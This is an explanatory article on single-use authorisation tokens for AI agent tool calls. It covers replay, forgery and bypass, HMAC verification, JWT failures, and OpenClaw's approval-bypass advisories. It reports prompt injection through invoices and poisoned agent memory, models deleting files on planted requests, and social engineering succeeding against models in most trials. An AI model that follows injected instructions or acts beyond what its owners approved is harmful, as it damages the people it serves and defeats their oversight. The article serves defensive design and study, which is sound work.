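# Single-use authorisation tokens for AI tool calls: replay, forgery, bypass, and the checks that stop them

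## Single-use tokens and the three attacks on them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a function (the tool) and supplies its arguments, such as the amount and payee for a payment. The software around the model, the agent runtime, then runs that function against a bank's interface, a file system or a mail server. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway between agents and their tools, calls this "the point at which text becomes action".

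A single-use authorisation token is a small data object that names one approved action and carries proof of who approved it. The component that runs the tool accepts the token once, performs the action, and refuses the token after that. The common alternative is a standing credential such as an API key, a secret string that the agent's software sends with every request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that possession of the key is enough to authorise a request. The service receiving the request cannot tell whether it came from the intended agent or was provoked by an attacker's text. Unless a separate limit applies, the same key can authorise a $500 invoice payment or a $50,000 transfer to a stranger.

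Tickets of this kind are much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves the presenter's right to use a particular object. Their definition doesn't limit how often the holder may present the ticket. A single-use token adds that limit and narrows the right to one action with fixed arguments.

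### One payment, from proposal to effect

Suppose that an agent handles a small firm's invoices and asks to pay a supplier $500, a case close to the one that Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, use to introduce their own system. The call goes first to a router, the component that receives the agent's requests, applies the firm's policy and passes approved calls on. The policy requires a person's consent for any payment, so the router shows the firm's accountant the payee and the amount, and she approves. The router then hands the call to the issuer, which creates tokens and holds the key for doing so. (Router and issuer are often one program.) The issuer produces a token with these fields:

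| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that no other token has | Lets the executor record that this token is spent |
| Tool name | The payment tool | Rules out use with another tool |
| Argument digest | A hash of the tool's name, the payee and the $500 | Rules out a change of payee or amount |
| Intended executor | The firm's payment service | Rules out use at another service |
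| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | Limits how long a stolen copy is useful |
| Tag | Computed over all the other fields with the issuer's key | Shows that the issuer made the token |

The issuer returns the token to the agent, which presents it with the full call to the executor, the component that runs the tool. The executor works through its checks, adds the token's identifier to the redemption record (a stored list of used tokens) and instructs the bank. Accepting a token in exchange for running the action is called redemption. Money moves only at the last step. Until then a mistake is easy to correct, because the proposed call and the unused token are only data. Afterwards somebody has to ask the supplier for a refund, so the decisive checks belong at the executor.

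Real designs put more into the token. Xu and colleagues add the session, the task, and version numbers for the policy and the tool's description, so a token issued before a policy change stops working.

### Digests, tags and canonical form

The argument digest is the output of a hash function. The *Glossary* of digital-identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a hash function as a function that maps a string of any length to one of fixed length. With an approved hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. The payment's security depends on both properties. If somebody attaches the accountant's token to a call for $5,000, the executor hashes the new call, gets a different digest and refuses the call.

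A hash function works on bytes, and the same call can be written in bytes in many ways, with the payee or the amount first, with 500 or 500.00, and with or without spaces. Each version gives a different digest, so an honest call could fail the comparison because a software library reordered its fields. The issuer and executor therefore convert the call to a canonical form, one fixed way of writing it, before they hash it. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form for JSON, a text format for structured data. It has no whitespace between elements, sorts property names at every level, leaves lists in their original order and writes each number in only one way (4.50 becomes 4.5).

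The scheme can still cause problems for payments because it treats JSON numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. A seventeen-digit account number written as a number may therefore be rounded to a neighbouring one, so two accounts could have the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend strings for longer integers, but the same account number then gives different digests when written with and without spaces. Xu and colleagues handle this with rules for each tool that define which calls have the same effect, and they reject any call that the rules leave ambiguous.

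Anyone can compute a hash, so the token needs a tag as well as the digest to show who approved the payment. Designers mostly choose between two kinds of tag. A message authentication code (MAC) is computed with a secret key that the issuer and executor both hold. The key that checks a MAC can also make one, so an intruder who steals the executor's key can create tokens. With a digital signature, the issuer makes the tag with a private key and the executor checks it with a public key that cannot create new tags. The difference matters most when several executors share one key. With MACs, a break-in at the service that sends the firm's email would then let the intruder make tokens for the service that pays its suppliers.

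Either kind of tag has to cover every field, or an attacker can change the expiry or the executor's name without invalidating the tag. The identifier has to be a nonce, which NIST defines as a value that never repeats with the same key. A nonce can be predictable, although long random numbers are a convenient way to avoid repeats.

### Replay

Replay means presenting a genuine token again after it has been used, or in a context the issuer did not create it for. One definition in NIST's *replay attack* entry fits tool calls well: an attacker captures access-control information and retransmits it to produce an unauthorised effect. Suppose someone copies the $500 token from a log file. The agent's payment goes through, and 20 seconds later the copy reaches the executor with the same call. Everything in the copy is correct: the issuer's key made the tag, the digest matches, the executor is the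 right one, and it has 40 seconds left before it expires.

Signature verification accepts a replayed token because it is a calculation on the token's contents, which do not change when the token is used. NIST states in its definition of a digital signature that signatures do not protect against replay. To distinguish the second presentation from the first, the executor needs information stored outside the token, which the redemption record provides.

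The executor should record a token as used before it runs the call. *PACE* (2026), a design that admits each issued token at most once, points out that a verifier's acceptance does not by itself limit how many times the call runs, because somebody could replay the token while the first call is still running. An executor that makes a payment before recording the token is open to this replay. Checking that the token is unused and recording it as used should be one indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests could both find the token unused.

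The record also has to survive a restart. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker for coding agents that appends each nonce to a log and forces the log to disk before it accepts the request. The broker refuses requests with timestamps outside a 30-second window, so it has to remember nonces only for about that long. Similarly, the executor in the payment example can delete an identifier once the token's 60-second expiry has passed. With expiry but no record, the thief could reuse the token until it expired, collecting $500 each time.

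A thief might also present the copied token before the agent does. The bank then makes the payment the accountant approved, once. The agent's own attempt fails, but the firm has paid only what it meant to pay.

### Forgery

Forgery means presenting a token, or an approval field, that the issuer never created. An outsider can fill in most of the fields without knowing a secret, by choosing an unused identifier, naming the right tool and executor, setting an expiry a minute ahead and computing a correct digest. The redemption record lists only used tokens, so checking it does not catch a forged token with an unused identifier.

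The tag is the only field that requires the issuer's key, so the main defence against forgery is to verify the signature or MAC. To do this, the executor uses the key to check the tag against the fields as it received them. Code that checks only that a tag is present or has the right length does not prevent forgery.

A fuller record could narrow the gap by listing every token when it is issued and marking it when it is used. The executor could then refuse an invented identifier because it would match no entry. Safety would depend on who is allowed to write to the record, so the designer would still have to authenticate the issuer when it adds a token.

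### Bypass

Bypass means reaching the executor or the tool by a route where no component checks tokens. The agent's machine may still hold the bank's API key from before the firm installed the router, or the payment service may have an older endpoint for maintenance scripts. A call made this way presents no token, so the executor has no signature to verify or identifier to look up.

The defence is a mandatory approval path. Only the executor holds the bank credential, and every entrance to the executor requires a token. Saltzer and Schroeder used the name complete mediation for the rule that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to normal operation and also to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when entrances are easy to overlook. They also advised scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier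 check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. They held that protection should depend on keys, which are easier to guard than a design, so keeping the old entrance's address secret would not count as a defence.

Closing the side routes doesn't stop replay or forgery, because copied and forged tokens both arrive by the normal route. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tested an executor that runs an action only with a signed artifact, which is in effect a token. No attempt succeeded in 10,000 direct calls, 10,000 calls through a different software library and 10,000 presentations of an earlier artifact with a new request. Because the request had changed, the last of these tests the binding to one action more than the redemption record. The results are the developer's own, from a single workstation, and are hard to reconcile with the paper's coverage figures. The paper defines coverage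 as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid artifact, and reports 0.9987 with deliberate bypass attempts and 0.9993 without. Taken literally, that is 13 and 7 unauthorised executions per 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the remainder to test probes, injected faults and malformed requests, which explains why some attempts lacked an artifact but not why the formula counts them as executions.

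### When a check cannot finish

All of these defences can also fail because of ordinary faults, such as when the database holding the redemption record stops responding or the executor cannot load the public key. A fail-closed executor refuses the action whenever a check fails, cannot finish or gives an unclear result. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "fail-safe defaults", an idea they traced to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the system denies access by default and identifies the conditions that permit it.

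They argue that a faulty mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to refuse legitimate requests, which people notice quickly. A faulty mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let through requests it should block, and this may go unnoticed for a long time. Requiring explicit permission reduces availability, since the supplier may wait for the $500 while a database restarts. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that, by default, denies the call if its authorisation service is unavailable. Operators may switch it to allow such calls during development or migration, and the audit log records that they did.

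### What the agent may get wrong

All of this can happen without a hostile agent. The agent may read an invoice that contains an instruction to change the payee, an attack known as prompt injection. It may retry after a timeout when the bank has already paid but the confirmation was lost. It may also pay an invoice that nobody asked it to pay. Xu and colleagues include honest retries in their threat model, along with an adversary who copies tokens and races requests against each other. A retry can also lead the issuer to create a new token for an approval that has already been used (reissuance), which a record of spent tokens does not catch.

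Uchibeke reports a live test with a $5,000 bounty in which social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. This is evidence that models do go beyond what they should, but the attackers were pushing the model, so the figure doesn't measure how often models overreach unprompted. Uchibeke's company also develops the control under test.

The cause hardly matters for the executor. A field that reads "approved" and the model's summary of what the accountant agreed to both come from the model, whose reliability is in doubt. In *Names Are Not Objects*, each request includes a free-text statement of intent, which reviewers see and the log keeps, but the broker never uses it to authorise anything. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) applies the same distinction to tokens. The model may ignore an instruction that risky calls require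 a token, but a runtime check before execution works whatever the model writes, provided that no call can bypass it. The paper therefore distinguishes attempted calls from executed ones. If an agent repeatedly attempts a forbidden payment and the runtime refuses it every time, the agent may need replacing, but the firm has not lost the money.

The designer has to take some things on trust. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot forge the user's confirmation or return the stored record to an earlier state, and Uchibeke assumes intact signing keys and a runtime that calls the check before each tool runs. The designer also has to trust the accountant's judgement. If the agent misled her about whose account it was, the token is genuine, unused and correctly presented, but the wrong person still receives $500.

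## Forged tokens: the verifier on a file-deletion tool

The tag on the accountant's token protects the firm only if the executor's code checks it properly. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Jun Wen Leong built and tested such a check for a tool that deletes files. The agent in these experiments has a memory, a store of records it reads back later. An attacker who can write to that store may leave a fake administrator's order to delete everything. In the corrected version of the paper, dated 20 October 2026, Leong narrowed the earlier claims about enforcement to the checks that the experiments tested.

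The prototype checks tags in two places. Before the model runs, an admission check drops any memory record that lacks a valid tag. After the model requests a deletion, a separate check requires a tool token before the runtime may carry it out. This distinction affects how to read the results because the forgery trials all used memory records.

### What the tag covers

Both checks use HMAC-SHA256, a standard way of making a MAC out of the hash function SHA-256. For a secret key K and a message m, the tag is

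H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

where H is the hash function, opad and ipad are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit and ‖ joins them end to end. In words, the issuer hashes the message together with the key, then hashes the result together with the key again. This gives a tag of 256 bits. The verifier repeats the calculation on the fields it has received, and refuses them if its result differs from the tag.

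Leong tested the tool token in a sandbox, a folder tree set aside for the experiment, where files are actually deleted. The token's tag covers its identifier, the tool's name, a scope, the issue and expiry times, and the issuer. The scope is the folder /workspace/temp, and the model can choose what to delete inside it, whereas the accountant's token fixed the payee and the amount.

Leong also built a variant whose tag instead binds a hash of the arguments and a nonce, which makes it more like the accountant's token. The trials with deletion paths used the token with a scope, while the main trials of immediate reuse used the variant.

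A memory record's tag covers the record's name, its content, a label for its source, a timestamp and a hash of the previous record.

### What the runtime checks

The runtime issues the sandbox token before it calls the model and never shows it to the model, which simply writes an ordinary request to delete a path. If the runtime has issued no token, or the request names no path, it refuses at once. Otherwise it reads the tool's name and the path from the request and makes five checks:

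1. The tag matches the token's fields. This catches an invented token, and also a real one whose folder or expiry somebody has changed.
2. The token names the same tool as the request.
3. The token's scope covers the path in the request.
4. The token has not expired. Sandbox tokens last 300 seconds.
5. The token is not in the set of used tokens.

The scope check has to account for symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location. A path through such a link may begin with /workspace/temp and end somewhere else. Leong's earlier code missed this because it tidied up the path as text and then tested only whether it began with the permitted folder. The models made 34 deletion attempts through a link of this kind. The earlier check would have allowed all 34, while a newer check, which follows links before it compares, refused them all. The sandbox applied the newer check's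 result. Leong calculates that under the earlier check, 28 of the 36 trials in this group would have ended with a deletion outside the folder despite a correct tag.

### Why a plausible payload is not enough

An attacker without the key can fill in every field of a token except the tag, which they have to guess. A random guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being correct, roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. Changing the other fields doesn't improve the odds, because any change requires a different tag.

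An attacker may study real tokens to learn how to forge new ones. An agent following the attacker's text could even request tokens for one folder after another of the attacker's choosing, and so collect messages with correct tags. Cryptographers' standard for this situation, existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, is defined as a game. The attacker chooses messages one at a time and receives the correct tag for each. The attacker wins by producing a message they did not submit, with a tag that the verifier accepts. A MAC meets the standard if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. "Existential" means that any new message counts, even a meaningless one, so a MAC that meets the standard is also safe against useful forgeries.

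Leong assumes that HMAC-SHA256 meets this standard, that the key stays secret, that the code is correct and that the encoding is canonical, and describes the security argument as informal. Unforgeability doesn't protect against replay, because resubmitting an old message with its real tag doesn't count as a win in the game. It also doesn't protect against an issuer that tags harmful requests, because the attacker in the game can get a tag for any message they choose.

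### What the trials tested

Leong ran nine scenarios with GPT-5.1, Claude-Sonnet-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, with 50 trials per model in each scenario. In trials that reached the model, the model could make up to three calls and try again after a refusal. Leong counted deletions by comparing the files before and after, so the count doesn't depend on the verifier's messages. In the table, a "planted request" is a record that asks for a deletion and carries a genuine tag, because a source with a valid key passed on the attacker's text.

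| What the trial presented | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or untagged memory records | 750 | The admission check refused all 750 |
| Planted request, no tool token issued | 150 | 123 attempts, all refused |
| Planted request, target outside the token's folder | 36 | 31 attempts, all refused (3 because they named no path) |
| Planted request, path that climbs out of the folder | 36 | 21 attempts, all refused |
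| Planted request, path through a symbolic link | 36 | 34 attempts, all refused |
| Planted request, target inside the token's folder | 42 | Deletion in 31 trials |
| Deletion approved by the owner | 150 | Deletion in 120 trials |
| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 trials |

The 750 refusals in the first row concern memory records. Leong made 150 records of each of five kinds: tagged with the wrong key, changed after tagging, older than the 300-second limit, carrying a used nonce, or with no tag at all. Leong did not use a forged tool token in any of the 1,350 trials, and lists forged and leaked tool tokens among the threats left out of the evaluation.

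Leong calls the exercise a test of functional correctness. Code that compares tags refuses a wrong one every time, so another 750 trials would have added very little. The result is evidence that the developer connected the checks properly. This is useful because the first version of the evaluation also reported 750 refusals out of 750, but its log later showed that the code had refused 300 replayed records because of an invalid tag. The checks on age and prior use had never caused a refusal. In the corrected run, each bad record failed the check Leong had designed it to fail.

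None of the 1,350 trials deleted a file outside a token's scope, but 750 of them stopped before the model ran and could not have deleted anything. The 83 attempts that the runtime refused because the target lay outside the folder are more informative. If those attempts were independent, zero successes in 83 would put the true success rate below 3.5% with 95% confidence. Leong points out that they are not independent, because they come from sixteen payloads and three models. They are still useful because real models wrote the paths.

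In the row where 31 of 42 trials ended in an unwanted deletion, every check worked as designed. The record had a genuine tag, the runtime held a valid token, and the file was inside the permitted folder. The verifier can confirm that a deletion is permitted, but not that the owner wanted it. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each deleted files in all 14 of their trials, and Claude-Sonnet-5 did so in 3 of 14. A limit of 500 output tokens per call may partly explain Claude's low figure. With a limit of 4,096, it deleted files in 8 of 14 trials, although a difference that size could be chance. The lower limit had also cut off many of Claude's legitimate deletions, which rose from 25 to 49 out of 50 under the higher one.

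To test immediate reuse, Leong took 452 tokens of the variant with the argument hash and presented each one again directly after the model had used it. The issuer refused them all. The whole test ran in a single process, so it doesn't show whether the issuer would refuse a used token after a restart. That depends on how the program stores used identifiers.

Leong also describes a battery of 473 attacks that found one flaw. Only 33 cases tested the checks by calculation, and at least two of those were controls that the code should have accepted. The other 440 never reached the gate, and the log records them as failures for the attacker by design. The flaw was in the freshness check on memory records. The code refused a record if its age was too high, but a record dated 600 seconds in the future had a negative age and passed. Leong's repair refuses any record dated more than five seconds ahead.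 Only somebody with a valid key could have exploited the flaw, since the record still needed a correct tag.

Leong released no code with the paper, so other researchers can't rerun the trials or look for the kind of fault that Leong found in the first version's log.

### How verification fails

Many of the known mistakes in checking tags come from JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a widely used format in which a header names the algorithm and a tag can protect both the header and the contents. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) collects these mistakes and gives rules against them. It was published as RFC 8725 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An August 2026 draft with the same title, intended to replace it, adds faults found later (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026).

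The best-known fault is verifying a token with whichever algorithm its header names, as some JWT libraries did. When the header named HMAC and the application expected an RSA signature, such a library used the RSA public key as the shared secret. Anyone can obtain a public key, so anyone could compute a tag that passed. Sheffer and colleagues require libraries to let the application specify the permitted algorithms and to use no others. They also require that each key be used with exactly one algorithm and that the code check this every time it uses the key.

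A related fault is to treat a missing tag as a valid one. The JWT format allows the algorithm "none" for tokens without a tag, and some libraries reported such tokens as valid without checking anything. Some developers then blocked the exact spelling "none", but their code elsewhere ignored case, so versions with different capitalisation got through. The 2026 draft by Sheffer and colleagues recommends listing permitted algorithms rather than forbidden ones, because nobody can predict every unsafe value.

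RFC 8725 accepts the "none" algorithm where something else protects the token, such as an encrypted connection. That exception doesn't help an executor that receives tokens from an agent, because the connection protects the token in transit but doesn't prove that the agent didn't write it. For the same reason, successful decryption can't replace a signature check when anyone can encrypt a message to the executor. The draft cites a 2023 vulnerability in which software failed to distinguish decryption from signature verification.

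Code can also check one thing and act on another. The draft describes applications that verify a token in one JSON layout and then extract its contents as if it were in another, so the contents they use are not the ones they verified. Leong's sandbox has a milder version of this problem. It builds the model's context from the text it submitted to the admission check, not from the record the check approved. The trials therefore show that the prototype keeps rejected text away from the model, but not that the model sees only bytes covered by a tag. The fix is for the verifier to return the contents it checked, and for later steps to use only those.

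A token with a correct tag may still come from the wrong issuer or be meant for a different service. RFC 8725 requires the application to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer named in the token. If one issuer serves several applications, each token must also name its audience, the service that may accept it, and a service must reject any token that doesn't name it as the audience. Without this rule, the firm's email service could take a token it had properly received and present it to the payment service. The tag on Leong's sandbox token covers an issuer but no audience, which does no harm with a single executor. But if a firm ran the same tool on a test machine and a live one, with the same key and folder names, a token for the test machine would pass all five checks on the live one.

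Similar confusion can arise when one key serves two purposes. Leong's prototype tags both memory records and tool tokens. If both used the same key, a record whose bytes could also pass for a token would carry a correct tag for an action that nobody approved. Leong prevents this by using a separate random key for each. Sheffer and colleagues list separate keys among several remedies, along with a field that states the token's type. They also require that the rules for one kind of token reject every other kind. According to their draft, the generic type label "JWT" isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish one kind from another.

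### Who can make tokens

A weak key lets an attacker forge tokens despite these checks. If a developer uses a memorable password as a MAC key, anyone who obtains a single token can try likely passwords on their own computer until one reproduces the tag. The executor can't limit these guesses because they never reach it. RFC 8725 forbids using such passwords as MAC keys. A long random key prevents this guessing, but the designer then has to decide where to keep it.

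Anyone who holds a MAC key to check tokens can also make them. This matters little in Leong's prototype, where the runtime does both jobs and the keys exist only in the memory of the running process. It matters more when the executor runs on another machine and needs its own copy of the key. A designer can limit the damage by giving each executor a different key, so that someone who steals the email service's key can make only email tokens. An intruder who controls the email service hardly needs forged tokens, because they can already send email. But a key can also leak by itself, through a backup or a configuration file, and whoever finds it can then make tokens without controlling the service.

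Shared keys also weaken the evidence after something goes wrong. If the payment service reports a valid token for $5,000 and the firm denies issuing it, the tag can't settle the dispute, because either side could have computed it. Leong notes this limit and explains that the paper uses "signature" only as shorthand for a MAC.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses digital signatures in a comparable system. Its policy engine signs each token with an Ed25519 private key, and a separate gateway in front of the tools checks the signature with the public key. The gateway can verify the signature without contacting the issuer, but it needs current information for its other checks, including whether the issuer has revoked the token and how many calls remain on it. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The paper assumes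 that attackers can't forge signatures, so its benchmark results don't test whether they can.

With signatures, one private key can still authorise everything, and Leong's evaluation doesn't cover theft of that key. Leong's prototype also has no procedure for replacing or revoking keys. A real deployment needs one, because after a theft the executor has to stop trusting the old key before it can safely accept another token. Short expiry times help with routine replacement, since the last tokens signed with the old key soon expire. They don't stop a thief, who can sign new tokens with any expiry time.

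Microsoft disclosed such a theft in July 2023. Intruders had acquired one of its private keys for signing consumer-account tokens, and they used it to forge tokens and read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The signatures on the forged tokens were mathematically correct, so verifying them could not expose the fraud. A missing check made the theft worse, because Microsoft's code also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key for business accounts.

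## Forged and reused approvals: the repairs made to OpenClaw

Unlike Microsoft's intruders, an attacker could forge an approval without a signing key in early versions of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The machine that ran a command accepted an unprotected field in the request as proof of approval. The developers fixed this flaw in February 2026. Over the next month, they also fixed flaws that let someone use a genuine approval on the wrong machine, with different settings or with a different script.

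People run OpenClaw on their own computers and instruct it through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a central program, the gateway, that authenticates every connection and passes commands to the node host, a program on each connected machine. A command runs with full access to that machine's files unless the operator confines it to a container. The operator can also require approval before a command runs, and the gateway then holds the command until a person decides. In the example of the accountant's payment, the gateway would be both router and issuer, and the node host would be the executor.

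Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories (published notices of a fault and its repair) for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 by 15 May. The totals partly reflect how many people were looking for faults, since the project had become popular within weeks. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the main pattern to the design, in which each layer, and often each place in the code, decided separately whom to trust.

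Several of these advisories concern the approval itself. The table lists five of them in the order of their repair.

| Advisory | Fault | Missing binding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28473 | A client without approval rights could approve commands | Decision to a caller entitled to make it | Check the original caller's rights |
| CVE-2026-28466 | The gateway passed on approval fields supplied by the client | Approval to a stored record and a requesting device | Rebuild the approval from the gateway's record and forward only listed parameters |
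| GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj | An approval for one machine worked on another | Target machine | Store the machine's identity and refuse a mismatch |
| CVE-2026-32058 | An approval still worked after environment variables changed | Environment variables | Store a hash of them and refuse a mismatch |
| CVE-2026-32978 | A script could change after its approval | Contents of the script file | Refuse unless the software can bind exactly one file |

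### Who may approve

A client with permission only to send chat messages could approve a command awaiting approval, because the chat route submitted the decision through an internal connection with higher privileges. The direct approval route already checked the caller's permission. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026), a database copy of the project's advisory, the gateway now requires a client approving by chat to hold approval or administrator rights. The fault mainly affected shared installations, where an operator had given clients different rights.

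The repair applies complete mediation to the approval step, which could be reached by two paths but checked permissions on only one. When a privileged component acts for somebody else, it has to check that person's rights, not its own. The later repairs depend on this one because, if the wrong person approves a command, the gateway still records it as approved, and a node host that trusts the record will accept it.

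### Approval fields supplied by the caller

In CVE-2026-28466, the gateway forwarded approval fields that the client had written, and the node host accepted them in place of its own approval step. Anyone who could log in to the gateway with permission to send commands could therefore run any command on a connected machine that accepted commands. This is closer to forgery than to the "bypass" in the advisory's title, because the request took the normal route and carried an approval that the gateway had never issued.

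GCVE's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026) describes the repair in version 2026.2.14. The gateway now removes approval fields from the client's input and adds its own approval fields only if the request refers to a valid approval in the gateway's records and the context matches. The identifier in the request only refers to a record, so an invented one has no effect unless it happens to match a real approval.

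Someone might still copy a real identifier, so the gateway also ties each one to the device that asked for the approval and refuses it from any other client. A person may take several minutes to decide, and the client may briefly lose its connection in that time. The device's identity stays the same when it reconnects, so the client doesn't have to ask again, as it would if the approval were tied to a single network connection.

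The third change makes the gateway forward only parameters on a fixed list. Removing the known approval fields would have fixed the reported fault, but a developer might later add another internal field and forget to remove it from client input. With the list, the gateway drops the new field until somebody allows it. Sheffer and colleagues recommend the same approach for the algorithms that a token may name.

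In general, the state of an approval must come from the issuer's store, not from the request. A signed token can travel with the request because its tag shows who wrote it, but the record of whether it has been used must still come from a store. OpenClaw's original approval field had neither a tag nor a stored record.

All the changes in the advisory are in the gateway. The node host still depends on the gateway to look up the approval correctly, and would be exposed if another program could send it commands directly. A signed token would let the node host check the approval itself, although an intruder who controlled the gateway could probably sign tokens too.

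### Machine, environment and script

Once approvals came from the gateway's records, their safety depended on what each record contained. If the gateway compares only certain fields before it lets a command run, an approval is valid in every situation where those fields have the same values. The approval can then be replayed with a different value in any other field that affects what the command does.

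The first such field was the target machine. When an operator approved a command for one machine, the same approval would also work on another machine connected to the gateway. A command that clears a test server might do serious damage on a live one. According to OSV's database copy of *Node exec approvals could be replayed across nodes* (2026), version 2026.2.23 requires each approval request to name the machine, stores that name with the approval, and refuses the command if it arrives for a different machine. This is the audience check that Leong's file-deletion token lacked, and it matters more here because one OpenClaw gateway may control many machines.

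The next field was the environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. They can change what the program does even if the command is identical. Someone with access to an approval's identifier could reuse the approval with different variables. OSV's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026) describes the repair in version 2026.2.26. Each approval now covers the command and its arguments, the working directory, the agent and session, and a hash of the environment variables. The developers also banned one variable outright.

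The new binding carries a version number, and the gateway no longer accepts approvals in the older format. Developers often keep supporting an older format so that existing clients still work, but here that would have let an approval without the new fields skip the new comparison. The gateway now refuses any approval whose binding is missing or doesn't match. At worst, an operator with an old client has to upgrade it.

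The flaw involving script files took longer to fix. An approval covered the command that ran a script, but not always the script's contents, so somebody could change the file after the operator approved the command and before the script ran. A digest of the command would still have matched, because the command's text stayed the same. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

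According to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), the developers began the first repair on 7 March by tying approvals to the contents of shell scripts and of scripts in a few other languages. A review the next day found two script-running programs that this change had missed. The developers added both on 9 March, in what the advisory calls a complete fix.

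Four days later the project published CVE-2026-32978, which concerned further script runners. According to OSV's *Unrecognized script runners could bypass system.run approval integrity* (2026), the code could find script files only for a fixed list of programs. For any other program, it recorded no file and so skipped the final comparison. Adding more programs to the list would still have left the check open to bypass through an unlisted runner.

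From version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw refuses to run a command that executes a script unless it can identify exactly one local file and bind the approval to it. An unfamiliar script runner now causes a refusal, whereas before the command would run. This change applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to the binding. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27159* (2026) describes a closely related advisory with the same repair in the same release.

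### What the approver saw

An approval can also cover exactly the command that runs and still mislead the person who gave it. OSV's *Node-host approvals could show misleading shell payloads instead of the executed argv* (2026) describes an approval screen that could show only an inner part of a longer command. In version 2026.3.11, the developers made the approval cover the exact command, with the extracted part shown only as a secondary preview.

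A similar problem appeared in July. GitLab's *Exec approval display truncation could hide the command being approved* (2026) reports that the screen could cut off the end of a very long command, which would still run in full. Version 2026.5.18 fixed it. Binding more fields to the record would not have solved either problem, because the record could match the command that ran while both differed from what the operator had read.

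### How approvals work after the repairs

*Exec approvals*, part of OpenClaw's current documentation, describes a stricter method for commands sent to other machines. The software prepares a plan before it asks for approval, and the gateway stores the plan with the approval. When the command is due to run, the gateway sends the stored plan and ignores any changes the caller has since made to the command, directory, agent or session. If the environment variables have changed, the gateway refuses the request.

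Running the stored copy of a command is simpler than comparing it with the caller's version. The gateway never uses the caller's version, so it doesn't need a canonical form to check whether the two are equivalent. But a caller that edited the command may believe the edited version ran when the original did. A refusal, as with the environment variables, shows the caller that the versions differ.

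An operator can approve a command once or give lasting permission. OpenClaw rejects a second use of a one-time approval, and by default it refuses a command that needs approval if it can't reach an approval screen. The documentation still calls file binding "best-effort" because a script can load other files in ways that OpenClaw doesn't model. Even when OpenClaw finds the one file it requires for binding, that file may not contain all the code that runs.

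The documentation also states that approvals are "not a per-user auth boundary". Anyone who can log in to the gateway counts as a trusted operator, so approvals are meant to reduce accidents, not to protect operators from each other. By default, OpenClaw now runs commands on the gateway and connected machines without asking for approval, so the repaired checks protect an installation only if its operator has turned approvals on.

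### Severity and exploitation

Advisory publishers rate severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use.

| Advisory | Affected versions | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28473 | Before 2026.2.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2026-28466 | Before 2026.2.14 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj | Up to 2026.2.22-2 | Not given | 6.9 |
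| CVE-2026-32058 | Up to 2026.2.25 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| CVE-2026-32978 | Before 2026.3.11 | 8.0 | 9.4 |

The two scores for CVE-2026-28466 come from GitLab's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026) and from *Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* by VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE number. Both rate the fault as critical, even though the attacker must first log in, because a successful attack gives control of other machines.

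Differences between the scores often reflect the raters' judgement. For CVE-2026-32978, MITRE's *Approval Bypass via Unrecognized Script Runners* (2026) lists the attack as highly complex in the 3.1 rating and as simple in the 4.0 rating. The two other advisories about changed script files describe nearly the same fault but have 3.1 scores of 6.3 and 7.3. VulnCheck also revised its rating of CVE-2026-28473 within a day, according to the change history at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2026). It had first assumed that an attacker needed no login.

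The environment-variable fault has low severity scores, although the text of its advisory rates it medium. According to the advisory, an attack requires approvals to be switched on, commands to run through a node host, and access to an approval's identifier in the same context. Most installations with a single operator don't depend on that arrangement. The missing field still matters for operators who do, because a command could have a different effect from the one a person approved.

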